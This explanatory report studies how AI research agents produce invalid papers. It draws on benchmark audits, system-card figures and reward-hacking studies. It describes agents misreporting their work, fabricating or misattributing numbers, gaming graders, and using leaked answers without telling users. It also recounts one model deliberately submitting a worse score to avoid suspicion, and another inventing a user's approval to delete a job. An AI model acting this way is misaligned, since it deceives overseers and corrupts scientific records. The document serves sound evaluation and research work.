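Lee and colleagues used an AI judge to make this comparison for 135 papers in their benchmark *Into the Unknown*, released in October 2026. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics, materials science and machine learning for science. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half are exploratory like this one, so the agent must first work out which experiment would answer the question.

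Nine agents each wrote a paper on each of the 15 problems and submitted it with their code and logs. They had internet access and, for six of the problems, eight high-end graphics processors. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, until it judged the submission complete or had done five rounds.

The scientists' conditions became two lists of questions for the judge. One covers the deliverables and the science, and the other covers integrity, with about 18 criteria per submission. Many of the integrity criteria are specific to the problem. In a task about plasma waves on a quantum chip, for example, the agent has to simulate the full range of states, which doubles with every added quantum bit. Simulating only the states with a single excitation would take much less computation, but it would remove the effect under study. A paper that described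 the full simulation when its code ran the reduced one would report something the code could not produce. The agent also had to disclose any change to the fixed settings, and under the task's instructions a silent change counted as deception if the paper claimed to have followed the rules.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only one contained everything the scientists had required. The files or records were inadequate in 128, for instance because the training log for each seed was missing. The judge also found that 83 missed the scientific targets. This is a weaker criticism because good research ideas often fail. The table shows how the agents differed on integrity.

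| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Paper and code do not match | Numbers contradict the evidence | Claims work that was not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
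| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All nine | 21 | 90 | 85 | 68 |

One submission can appear in several columns. The judge found hardcoded results in two submissions and misreported baseline scores in 15. These agents misdescribed experiments they had run far more often than they hardcoded a final score.

A submission fails the check if it fails a single criterion, so a failed check does not mean that a paper is mostly false. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria independently would pass only 0.95^18 ≈ 40% of the time. But the strictness of the check does not explain the zeros in the table. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, GPT-6 Astra would pass on 13 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each, while the other six agents would still pass on none. Those six met between 54% and 67% of the integrity criteria.

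Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5 met 60% of the integrity criteria, and its successor Opus 5.5 met 90%.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, the same model as the agent with the best record, which is a reason for caution. Each submission was graded four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the gradings agreed. In a separate comparison on a few of the papers, the judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal, but those judgments were not about integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a Claude model, which was more lenient but also ranked OpenAI's agents first. The order of the companies is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 114.

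### Four hundred epochs or 320

In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined the judge's verdicts on the 2,376 individual integrity criteria, 469 of which failed. Criteria that compare the paper with its code failed most often, in 52% of cases. Criteria on whether reported numbers trace back to recorded outputs failed in 38% of cases, and those on whether the agent kept to the method it announced beforehand failed in 27%.

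The mismatches described in the judge's written reasons vary in seriousness. One paper claimed 400 epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs show 320. Another claimed ten seeds, but the agent had run nine. A third described an "identical schedule" for conditions that had different schedules in the records. A fourth described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied.

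The missing tenth seed would barely change an average. The missing term is far more serious, because readers will credit the result to something that did not contribute to it. Both fail the integrity check, so a mismatch in 90 submissions does not mean that all 90 reached wrong conclusions. Counting the wrong conclusions would take an expert in each field, and neither group did this. Even a harmless mismatch can cause confusion, because someone who tries to reproduce the paper with 400 epochs will get a slightly different number and won't know why.

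Once Alfaqeeh and colleagues allowed for which agent and which problem was involved, they found no detectable link between the length of a run and whether the submission passed the integrity check. Submissions that passed took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2, but the slow agents were mostly the weak ones.

### "41/41 runs complete"

In one of Claude Fable 5's submissions, the agent planned to test four families of kernels (here, mathematical functions rather than GPU programs) at two values of a setting, 6 and 7, but the script that launched the runs included these families only at 7. The agent then wrote a second script to check that every run had finished. Because this script took its list of runs from the launcher, it reported 41 of 41 runs complete with no outputs missing, although four planned runs had never started.

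The same error in the deception experiment would look like this.

```python
plan = [(bot, seed) for bot in "ABC" for seed in (1, 2, 3)]

launched = [(bot, seed) for bot in "AB" for seed in (1, 2, 3)]
for run in launched:
    train_and_test(run)

finished = [run for run in launched if has_result(run)]
print(f"{len(finished)}/{len(launched)} runs complete")
```

The program prints "6/6 runs complete". If the last two lines used `plan` instead of `launched`, it would print "6/9". The check would detect a launched run that crashed, but not a run missing from the `launched` list. The agent kept relying on its own checker in later reviews, so the extra rounds of review that the researchers had built in did not help.

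Lee and colleagues looked for three behaviours of this kind, chosen in advance, in 64 recorded sessions. An AI model first marked possible cases, and three of the researchers then judged each one. They disagreed on 36 of 192 verdicts and settled these by discussion.

In 58 of the 64 sessions, the agent showed *lenient self-verification*, meaning that it treated a narrow check as proof of something broader, as in the 41/41 case, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. The other six sessions were all run by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 in the sample. The published list of inspected sessions includes none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the count of 58 comes from generally weaker agents.

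In one session, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to run ten seeds per method. Its own count showed ten for most methods but only one for the simplest baseline, which measures points on a fixed grid. In its next message, the agent still said the logs were complete, with ten seeds for all five methods. It was right to skip the other nine grid runs, because the grid involves no chance and they would have given the same score. But the claim of ten seeds for every method was false, and a short note in the paper would have corrected it.

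*Insufficient backtracking* appeared in 34 sessions. The agent knows it has missed a requirement but reports the shortfall instead of going back to fix it. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. The method also did worse on all three materials chosen to test whether it would generalise. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged these results and wrote its paper around them. This is a poor way to reach the scientist's goal, but it isn't deceptive, and many human researchers would publish the same result as a negative finding.

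*Self-directed scope reduction* appeared in 21 sessions. The agent, without permission, replaces the assigned work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim. If it drops a planned run this way and doesn't update the text, the paper is false.

Agents often write text before the work is finished, so it can go out of date. In another session by Claude Opus 4.8, the agent wrote that a comparison had ruled out one explanation for its results while runs for that comparison were still going. When they finished, it noted that the outcome "inverts what I had drafted" and corrected the text. The same paper described a list of 27 features, but its table showed 17, because the agent had added ten features later without updating the table. The agent had declared the paper "verified end to end" before it noticed this gap. Its checks until then had searched for compilation errors and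 leftover words such as "placeholder", so they could not detect missing rows. It later filled the gap and remarked that reading the whole text had turned up nine substantive errors that its searches could not find.

### Real numbers under the wrong label

In 85 of the 135 submissions, the judge found numbers that contradict the evidence, but it didn't record whether the agent had invented them or copied them from the wrong place. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were extraction errors or settings. They could trace 158 of the other 211 to a saved result for the quantity that the paper described, but could not trace the remaining 53.

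Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The annotators found no source for the other six. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already linked to a source. Weighting to correct for this lowers the share of unsupported numbers that appeared in the files from 89% to 81%.

The wrong labels fall into a few recurring patterns.

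| Pattern | What the paper reported | What the value was in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong model | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline |
| Wrong averaging | A mean error over three seeds | The error for one seed, or a different kind of error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control experiment | The error of another version of the method |
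| Unrelated line | A factor of 1.57 for extra quantum operations | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

The 73% in the deception experiment was averaged incorrectly. Reporting the wrong model's score is probably the most harmful pattern, because a paper that presents the baseline's score as its own method's no longer compares the two.

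The last two patterns raise a doubt about the 81%. A timer reading is an unlikely source for a count of quantum operations, and the match may be a coincidence. Coincidences are common in a large set of files. Suppose an agent makes up a score between 0 and 1 with three decimals, and its files contain 2,000 values spread evenly over that range. The chance that at least one of them matches the invented score is

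1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^2,000 ≈ 86%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues confirmed that searching agents' files for a reported number is a poor way to check it. They took 1,351 reported numbers, added 7 to the last decimal place of each, and searched the files for the altered values. About 88% still matched something.

So even if an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, the annotators might have found most of them somewhere in the files. The altered numbers may match more often than invented ones would, because they are close to real results, but the split of 47 to six is still weak evidence by itself. What the numbers matched is better evidence. An invented score would seldom match the baseline's score on the same metric, or the result from one of the three seeds that the paper claimed to average, and the annotators traced only a few numbers to unrelated lines. Misattribution is therefore probably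 the main source of unsupported numbers in these papers, but the figure of four in five is less certain than it looks.

Of the six numbers with no match, some came from earlier publications. Others appear to be quantities that the agent calculated while writing, such as a ratio of two logged values, and never saved. The rest had no candidate source, and the files alone are not enough to determine whether the agent made them up.

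The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators labelled 48 of the numbers separately and agreed on 94%, although both belong to the research team. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same, and all five changes went towards "wrong source". The true number of misattributions may therefore be slightly higher than the number labelled. All the papers come from a single benchmark in the computational sciences, and an agent that works in another field or keeps tidier files could make a different mix of errors.

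### Write-ups that oversell

A write-up can mislead even if its statements match the logs. The agents that Owen and Bye tested in October 2026 inflated their scores by repeating near-identical training runs, and they also oversold their methods. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol described their methods' mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

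On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement over the baseline. The corrected figure is 15%, so even an honest report that gave only the 35% would make the gain look more than twice as large.

The newer Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in its training data, tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. It then presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. Comparing the write-up with the code would confirm that the agent had made the change, but finding out how little it mattered would require rerunning the experiment without it.

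## Why models write such code, and whether they know

An agent's finished code seldom shows why it took a shortcut. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts in the deception experiment will not download, so the agent generates fake ones, trains the classifier on them and reports an accuracy of 85%. Lack of skill, the rewards the model received in training, and habits copied from human code could each produce that program. But these causes would lead to different behaviour in other situations and need different remedies.

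### Three explanations of one fake dataset

The simplest explanation is that the task was too hard. A language model writes by continuing the text so far, which it can always do, even when it cannot do the task. If it cannot work out why a download fails, it can still finish the program in a plausible way and have it print a plausible accuracy. The agent needs no motive to do this. It may not notice the problem, because recognising a worthless result often takes the same knowledge as producing a good one.

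Another explanation starts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks and a *grader*, usually a program or another model, scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Suppose a real solution is out of reach. The grader gives 1 point for work that looks correct and h for an honest report of failure, and deducts c when it catches a shortcut. If a shortcut escapes notice with probability q, its average reward is q − (1 − q)c, which is better than the reward for honesty when

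q > (h + c) / (1 + c).

A grader that only runs tests gives no credit for an honest failure (h = 0) and no penalty for a failed shortcut (c = 0), so any shortcut with some chance of passing has a higher expected score than an honest failure. If a pass is worth 1, h = 0.3 and c = 1, a shortcut would have to pass more than 65% of the time to be the better choice.

The agent may also be imitating the code it was trained on. Tutorials often begin with generated data so that anyone can run them, production code catches errors to keep a service running, and programmers leave placeholders for a colleague to fill in. A model trained on millions of such files could write the fake transcripts out of habit and lose track of them by the time it writes the paper.

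| | Too little skill | Rewards in training | Imitation of human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | Fewer shortcuts on the same task | More or fewer, depending on what training rewarded | Little change |
| Changed instructions | Little effect, since wording adds no skill | An effect if they change what the model expects to be rewarded | A clear coding rule should mostly work |
| Impossible tasks | Every model fills the gap unless it sees that the task is impossible | Many shortcuts, because nothing else can score | No more than on easy tasks |
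| Missing resources | Invented data, until somebody supplies the real data | Invented data if only finished work scored | Placeholder data, often labelled as such |

### Four attempts at a paper

All three patterns can appear within one small project. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four machine learning ideas from conception to publication with as little human help as possible. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. Three of the ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at the Agents4Science conference. Its errors were easier to repair because it only involved sampling and analysing chatbot answers, without training a model.

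One failure was *implementation drift*, in which an agent met a technical obstacle and simplified the method step by step instead of finding the cause. In one project, the agent replaced a planner that was supposed to search a tree of possible actions with a basic, well-known learning method after the training loops timed out. In another, one mistake in building the baseline led the agent to abandon the main research idea. This looks like a lack of skill, though an agent that expects credit for any finished program would do the same.

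The agents also reverted to familiar defaults. Claude Code repeatedly used outdated commands and an unmaintained software package despite explicit instructions to use modern alternatives. After an error, it would correctly identify the library as the cause and then go back to the old version. Imitation explains this better than the other two explanations, since the old version neither worked nor earned a score. But clear instructions were supposed to override imitation, and they didn't in this case.

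The most serious failure for a reader was that agents described worthless results, such as an error of exactly zero or an experiment with dummy reward signals, as successful tests of the hypothesis. Trehan and Chopra suspect the cause is training that rewards models for being agreeable. Lack of knowledge is at least as plausible in some cases. One agent, for example, went on to compare methods although its baseline scored 95% below published results. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that they studied only four ideas, identified the failures by observation and ran no experiments to separate the causes.

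### Stronger models

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the shortcuts, because stronger models don't consistently take fewer of them. Some comparisons do fit that explanation, such as the 15 open problems, where GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 papers and six other agents passed it on none. But Claude Opus 4.6 exploited planted leaks more often than the smaller Sonnet model, and METR recorded its highest cheating rate with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time.

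The longest comparison within one company comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to search training episodes for attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large group of coding tasks, earlier models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 earned reward by such cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes, compared with about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Attempts were far more common. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, Opus 4.8 flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

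A second classifier counted episodes where the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On shared tasks the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

These improvements are real, but they occurred in training, where Anthropic can see and repair the tasks. In a separate test, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solution had leaked into the project folder, for example in a reverted earlier change. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user. This rate was lower than those of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 but not clearly different from those of several other predecessors. The model could find the answer and say where it came from, so lack of skill explains little of this behavior.

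Even a rate of 0.06% may matter, because a million training episodes would include about 600 rewarded cheats, each making the behaviour slightly more likely.

### Changed instructions and impossible tasks

Impossible tasks remove differences in skill, because no model can solve them honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated less than all its predecessors on one set of impossible coding problems. The table gives the model's cheating rates on two sets of impossible tasks, followed by a later comparison from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The added text told the model not to hack in the first four rows, but in the last two it only stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

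| Model and test | Cheating without the added text | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible desktop tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible desktop tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one task built to tempt agents | 57% | 53% |
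| Claude Fable 5.2, the same task | 34% | 7% |

Adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't make a model a better programmer, so something other than skill must explain the fall from 34% to 7%. The fall is also hard to attribute to coding habits, because the sentence gave no coding rule. It is what the reward explanation predicts for a model that can tell what an evaluator wants. However, the result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Perhaps the sentence only clarified what the user cared about.

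The wording of instructions has had very uneven effects elsewhere. Strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short tasks of *ImpossibleBench*, while the validity rule in BaitBench lowered the overall rate only slightly. Agents also invented results after an installation or a data request failed, but all three explanations predict this, so missing resources are less useful for telling them apart.

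### Training on tasks that reward cheating

Anthropic's own training sometimes rewarded models for guessing passwords such as "admin" and "admin123". Some tasks that had the model operate a desktop computer opened on a login screen but didn't provide a password, and the model could score only by getting past the screen. Anthropic then built a test from desktop tasks that had not shown this fault in training. Every production model tried to guess or find credentials in 100% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 tampered more seriously in about 20%. A researcher's agent is in much the same position when it lacks the credentials for a dataset it needs.

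Anthropic then audited all its desktop tasks and found that about half rewarded hacking or made it possible. It had missed these flaws partly because it had tested the tasks with older, weaker models that could not find them. More capable models therefore make the incentive problem worse unless testing improves too. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training runs, so the removal cannot explain Mythos 5.1's low rates. It might have contributed to Fable 5.2's lower rates, but peralice found that this model still overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

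Training reinforces any hack that earns a high score, as *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* points out, and one experiment suggests that it can also teach the model to hack in other settings. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack them. It also became willing to tamper with its own reward function and, in simulated tests, to break into outside systems for an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks.

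When there was no evident grader, or no misaligned action that would have scored well, the trained model behaved as intended. Its written reasoning strongly emphasised satisfying the grader. This is the best causal evidence for the reward explanation, since the researchers changed the training and the model's behaviour changed as a result. But they chose the 80 environments for being hackable, so the experiment shows what such training can do, not how much of it ordinary models have received.

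### What the model believes the grader wants

Good work and work aimed at the grader usually look the same, because graders mostly reward good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed its grader preferred and observed whether its code changed too. Apollo Research and OpenAI published the method in July 2026 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

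They did this by further training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a certain style and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use the style, then

gap = R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for).

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows users. The opposition between the grader's and users' preferences matters because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

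Two of the styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The third was whether code should catch exceptions and return a fallback, or stop with an error. The researchers treated this as a matter of taste, which it may be in general software, but in an experiment, returning a fallback can turn a crash into a silent error.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over the three styles and 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that the gap in favour of the grader grew only because later checkpoints were better at absorbing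 documents.

The researchers also ran a higher-stakes test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
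| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so it did not learn to cheat from them. It stopped cheating because it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on tasks where it learned to edit the test files. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points on one of the styles, compared with 33 for the original model. Fallbacks followed the same trend. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

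So a model may write a fallback partly because it expects credit for one, and imitation can't fully explain even code that looks like an ordinary habit. How much of this code comes from expected credit is unknown, because Højmark and colleagues planted the beliefs and did not measure which ones normal training produces. The increase was smaller and less certain on the realistic programming exercises that most resemble a research agent's work. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of a model that OpenAI never released in that form.

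The three explanations probably apply to different parts of the same event. An agent usually starts writing such code when it meets an obstacle beyond its skill or resources. It learned the forms the code takes, such as a `try` block or a function called `make_fake_transcripts`, from human code. Rewards in training best explain why the agent goes on to produce a result that looks finished when it could stop. They are also the only good explanation for tricks that nobody would write in ordinary code, such as an object that compares as equal to everything.

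### Recognising a shortcut and meaning to deceive

An agent that writes "the test rows duplicate the training rows" in its trace and then copies their targets has recognised the shortcut. BaitBench found such recognition, or doubts about the method, in 59.3% of the runs that its judges agreed were hacking. An agent can recognise a shortcut without intending to deceive, since it may think the shortcut is allowed or plan to mention it later. Deceit also requires the agent to report something false or leave something out in order to mislead the reader.

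Some cases nearly meet that standard. Højmark and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model obtained the correct labels without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Lowering a score makes sense only if the aim is to influence what somebody believes. In the promise experiment, the late o3 checkpoint wrote "This is explicit deception" in its reasoning, then broke the promise without telling the user.

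Anthropic found another case while monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1. An experiment needed computing power that another job was using, and deleting that job required the user's explicit approval. The model quoted the user as approving the deletion, but the user had never written those words. Monitoring caught this and similar ways around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 reported using numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference was enough to change what the solution did. Peralice believed the model's account and at first took the grader's warnings for false alarms.

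There are serious reasons not to call this dishonesty in general. Published examples are the most striking ones, and the researchers say they picked the o3 transcripts by hand. A trace also doesn't reliably show why a model acted as it did. Højmark and colleagues note that reasoning often does not clearly match the final action, and a model can act on a belief it never writes down. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one.

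An agent can also lose track of its own work. Trehan and Chopra's agents forgot earlier decisions during long tasks and, when writing the paper, never opened some of the early files. If an agent wrote "dummy data for now" ten hours ago and no longer has that line in its context, its claim to have used real transcripts may be a careless mistake rather than a lie.

*Motivated reasoning* falls between forgetting and lying. Anthropic defines it as reaching conclusions that suit the task at hand and would change if the task were different. An agent whose full training run keeps timing out might decide that 400 transcripts are representative of 10,000, and then sincerely report a valid experiment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind its models' break-ins to real computer systems during security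 tests that summer. To test for it, researchers could give the agent the same 400 transcripts when a full run can finish, and check whether it still calls them representative.

A report can fairly be called dishonest if the trace shows that the agent recognised a problem shortly before writing the report, and the report contradicts what it recognised. Using the word doesn't require a view on whether the model has experiences. A mismatch between paper and code is not enough on its own to justify the word. Anthropic describes its classifier for false final reports as a measure of "lying", but a report could equally contradict the agent's actions because the agent forgot a change. Reports that vary with who will read them or what those readers will reward are better evidence of intent, but so far researchers have measured this mainly in short tests.

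### Remedies for each cause

If the agent lacks skill or resources, a group can supply the data in advance, ask for less, or give the agent an accepted way to stop. An accepted way to stop raises h in the formula for rewards, and it sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. If the cause is a habit, the agent needs a specific rule, such as "stop if the transcripts do not load". Trehan and Chopra's experience suggests that agents will sometimes break such a rule after an error, so the code should enforce it.

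Only developers can change the rewards. Qi and colleagues recommend attacking training environments to find their flaws, monitoring training transcripts, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that a hack is acceptable there, so that it does not learn to hack against its instructions. They expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models improve. If developers simply penalise dishonest reports, a model that follows its grader may learn when graders check for honesty instead of learning to be honest. Højmark and colleagues warn that alignment training could then fail where nobody is checking.

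The same problem affects prompts. Telling Fable 5.2 that somebody is measuring its behaviour might produce cleaner code. But if the model behaves well only when it expects a check, a trial run with that sentence in the prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave in an overnight run without it.

Agents often recognise their shortcuts, so asking them directly to list every change to the data, the method and the number of runs is worthwhile and takes very little effort. The 70.1% rate of silent use of leaked answers shows how much agents leave out when nobody asks. Even when asked, agents may forget some changes or deliberately hide them, so the research group also needs records that the agent did not write and cannot edit.

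## How often these errors reach published papers

An invalid result can be published when AI writes faulty experiment code and neither the authors nor the reviewers notice the fault. Suppose that researchers write 1,000 papers, AI writes the experiment code for 600 of them, and the code gives an invalid main result in 60 of those (10%). The authors fix half of the 60 before they submit, and reviewers reject 3 of the remaining 30 because of the fault. If reviewers otherwise treat all papers alike, about 2.7% of the published papers would be invalid for this reason.

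These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the code is invalid in 20% of cases and authors repair only a quarter of those cases, the share rises to about 8%.

Researchers have measured some of the steps by which errors in AI-written code reach publication, but mostly for papers that AI systems write. They have measured very little for papers by people who use AI for the code, which are surely far more common. It is hard even to find out which papers these are. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often hide how they use AI.

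| Link in the chain | Papers written by AI | Papers by people who used AI for the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the code | Nearly always, by design | No reliable figure |
| The code is invalid | Often, in tests of research agents | No reliable figure |
| The authors miss it | Known only in combination with the link above, from audits of finished papers | Indirect evidence: researchers mentioned reading the code in 19.4% of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected |
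| The reviewers miss it | AI reviewers missed over 85% of the faulty claims in one audit | No reliable figure |

### An audit of 144 AI-written papers

Chen and colleagues designed *FABSCORE* to check AI-written papers one claim at a time. A coding agent, Claude Code, first lists every number in a paper's tables and results section, along with the figure labels. It then reads the code and any saved logs for contradictions. This settles some claims, and the agent runs the experiments to check the rest.

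The agent gives each claim one of six verdicts. One is that the claim is verified. Three are for fabrication of the data, the experiment or the result, depending on whether the mismatch is in the input, the procedure or the reported value. The last two are for claims the agent cannot settle, because the code is missing or the evidence is too thin.

The papers come from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, the conference for papers with an AI as primary author. MLR-Agent came with *MLR-Bench*, and FARS is a multi-agent system from 2026.

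| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Not settled | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
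| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 144 | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

The overall rate of 21.2% doesn't describe any real population of papers, because it mixes systems from three years in proportions that the researchers chose. The rates for each source are more useful, but they also need careful interpretation.

The agent found that 11.7% of the claims in the accepted conference papers were fabricated, against 53.6% in the rejected ones, but it could not settle 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it did settle, the gap was much smaller, with 37% fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones. The audit included only papers with available code, which excluded 21 of the conference's 48 accepted papers.

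The last column depends on how many claims a paper makes. Accepted papers had about 90 on average and MLR-Agent papers about 18. If 1% of claims were wrong at random, 60% of papers with 90 claims would contain at least one error, but only 17% of papers with 18 would. So the 59.3% doesn't mean that most accepted papers reached a false conclusion. The groups are also small. The difference between accepted papers (16 of 27) and rejected papers (22 of 27) could be chance, and FARS's 3 of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 27%.

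Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did well because of its more advanced models and more elaborate team of agents. They also point out that The AI Scientist starts from a code template with fixed datasets, and none of its claims involved fabricated data. MLR-Agent has no template, and 13.6% of its claims involved fabricated data. This difference fits the earlier evidence that agents invent data when they cannot get real data, but the systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

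Fabricated data and experiments most often involved mocked data or hardcoded values, as in submissions 307 and 220. Of the 206 fabricated results, 85.9% conflicted with the system's own stored records. For example, one FARS paper reports a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the difference in its results file is 2.2.

*FABSCORE*'s definition of fabrication includes honest mistakes. Excluding faulty formulas and plain bugs would lower the overall rate from 21.2% to 16.6%. Some of the remaining cases are probably honest mistakes too, such as those where the code performed its steps in a different order than the paper describes.

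### How many fabrications the audit missed

Six AI researchers checked the detections in 30 of the papers, with two of them judging each one. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%, so when Claude Code flags a claim as fabricated, the paper and the code almost certainly disagree.

The researchers did not search the papers for fabrications that Claude Code had missed, because this would have taken too much work. The study therefore does not measure recall, the share of all fabrications that the agent finds. Results from OpenAI's Codex, which Chen and colleagues ran on the same 30 papers, suggest an upper limit. Codex raised more false alarms, but the experts confirmed 270 of its 337 detections. If the papers contain at least 270 fabrications, Claude Code found at most 53% of them.

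That ceiling is rough, because the two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently. If the ceiling holds for all 144 papers, the true share of fabricated claims is about 40% or more. Codex's extra detections may also have been less serious, but nobody seems to have checked. Either way, 21.2% is more likely to underestimate than overestimate how often these papers and their code disagree.

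### What reviewers catch

Agents4Science took place online in October 2025, and its organisers wanted to learn how well AI agents perform as authors and reviewers. It received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) scored each paper from 1 to 6. A human expert reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48.

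Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done in each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. Only 23.3% of the complete submissions reported at least 95% AI work in every stage, so a person had some part in most of these papers. Yet 38 of the 54 that Chen and colleagues audited contained at least one fabricated claim. Human involvement was evidently not enough to catch these errors, though the checklist doesn't record whether anyone read the code.

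The AI reviewers did little better, raising concerns about only 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 fabricated claims that *FABSCORE* had found in the 38 papers. They questioned about half of the fabricated data but only 10.2% of the fabricated experiments, which were by far the most common kind of fabrication.

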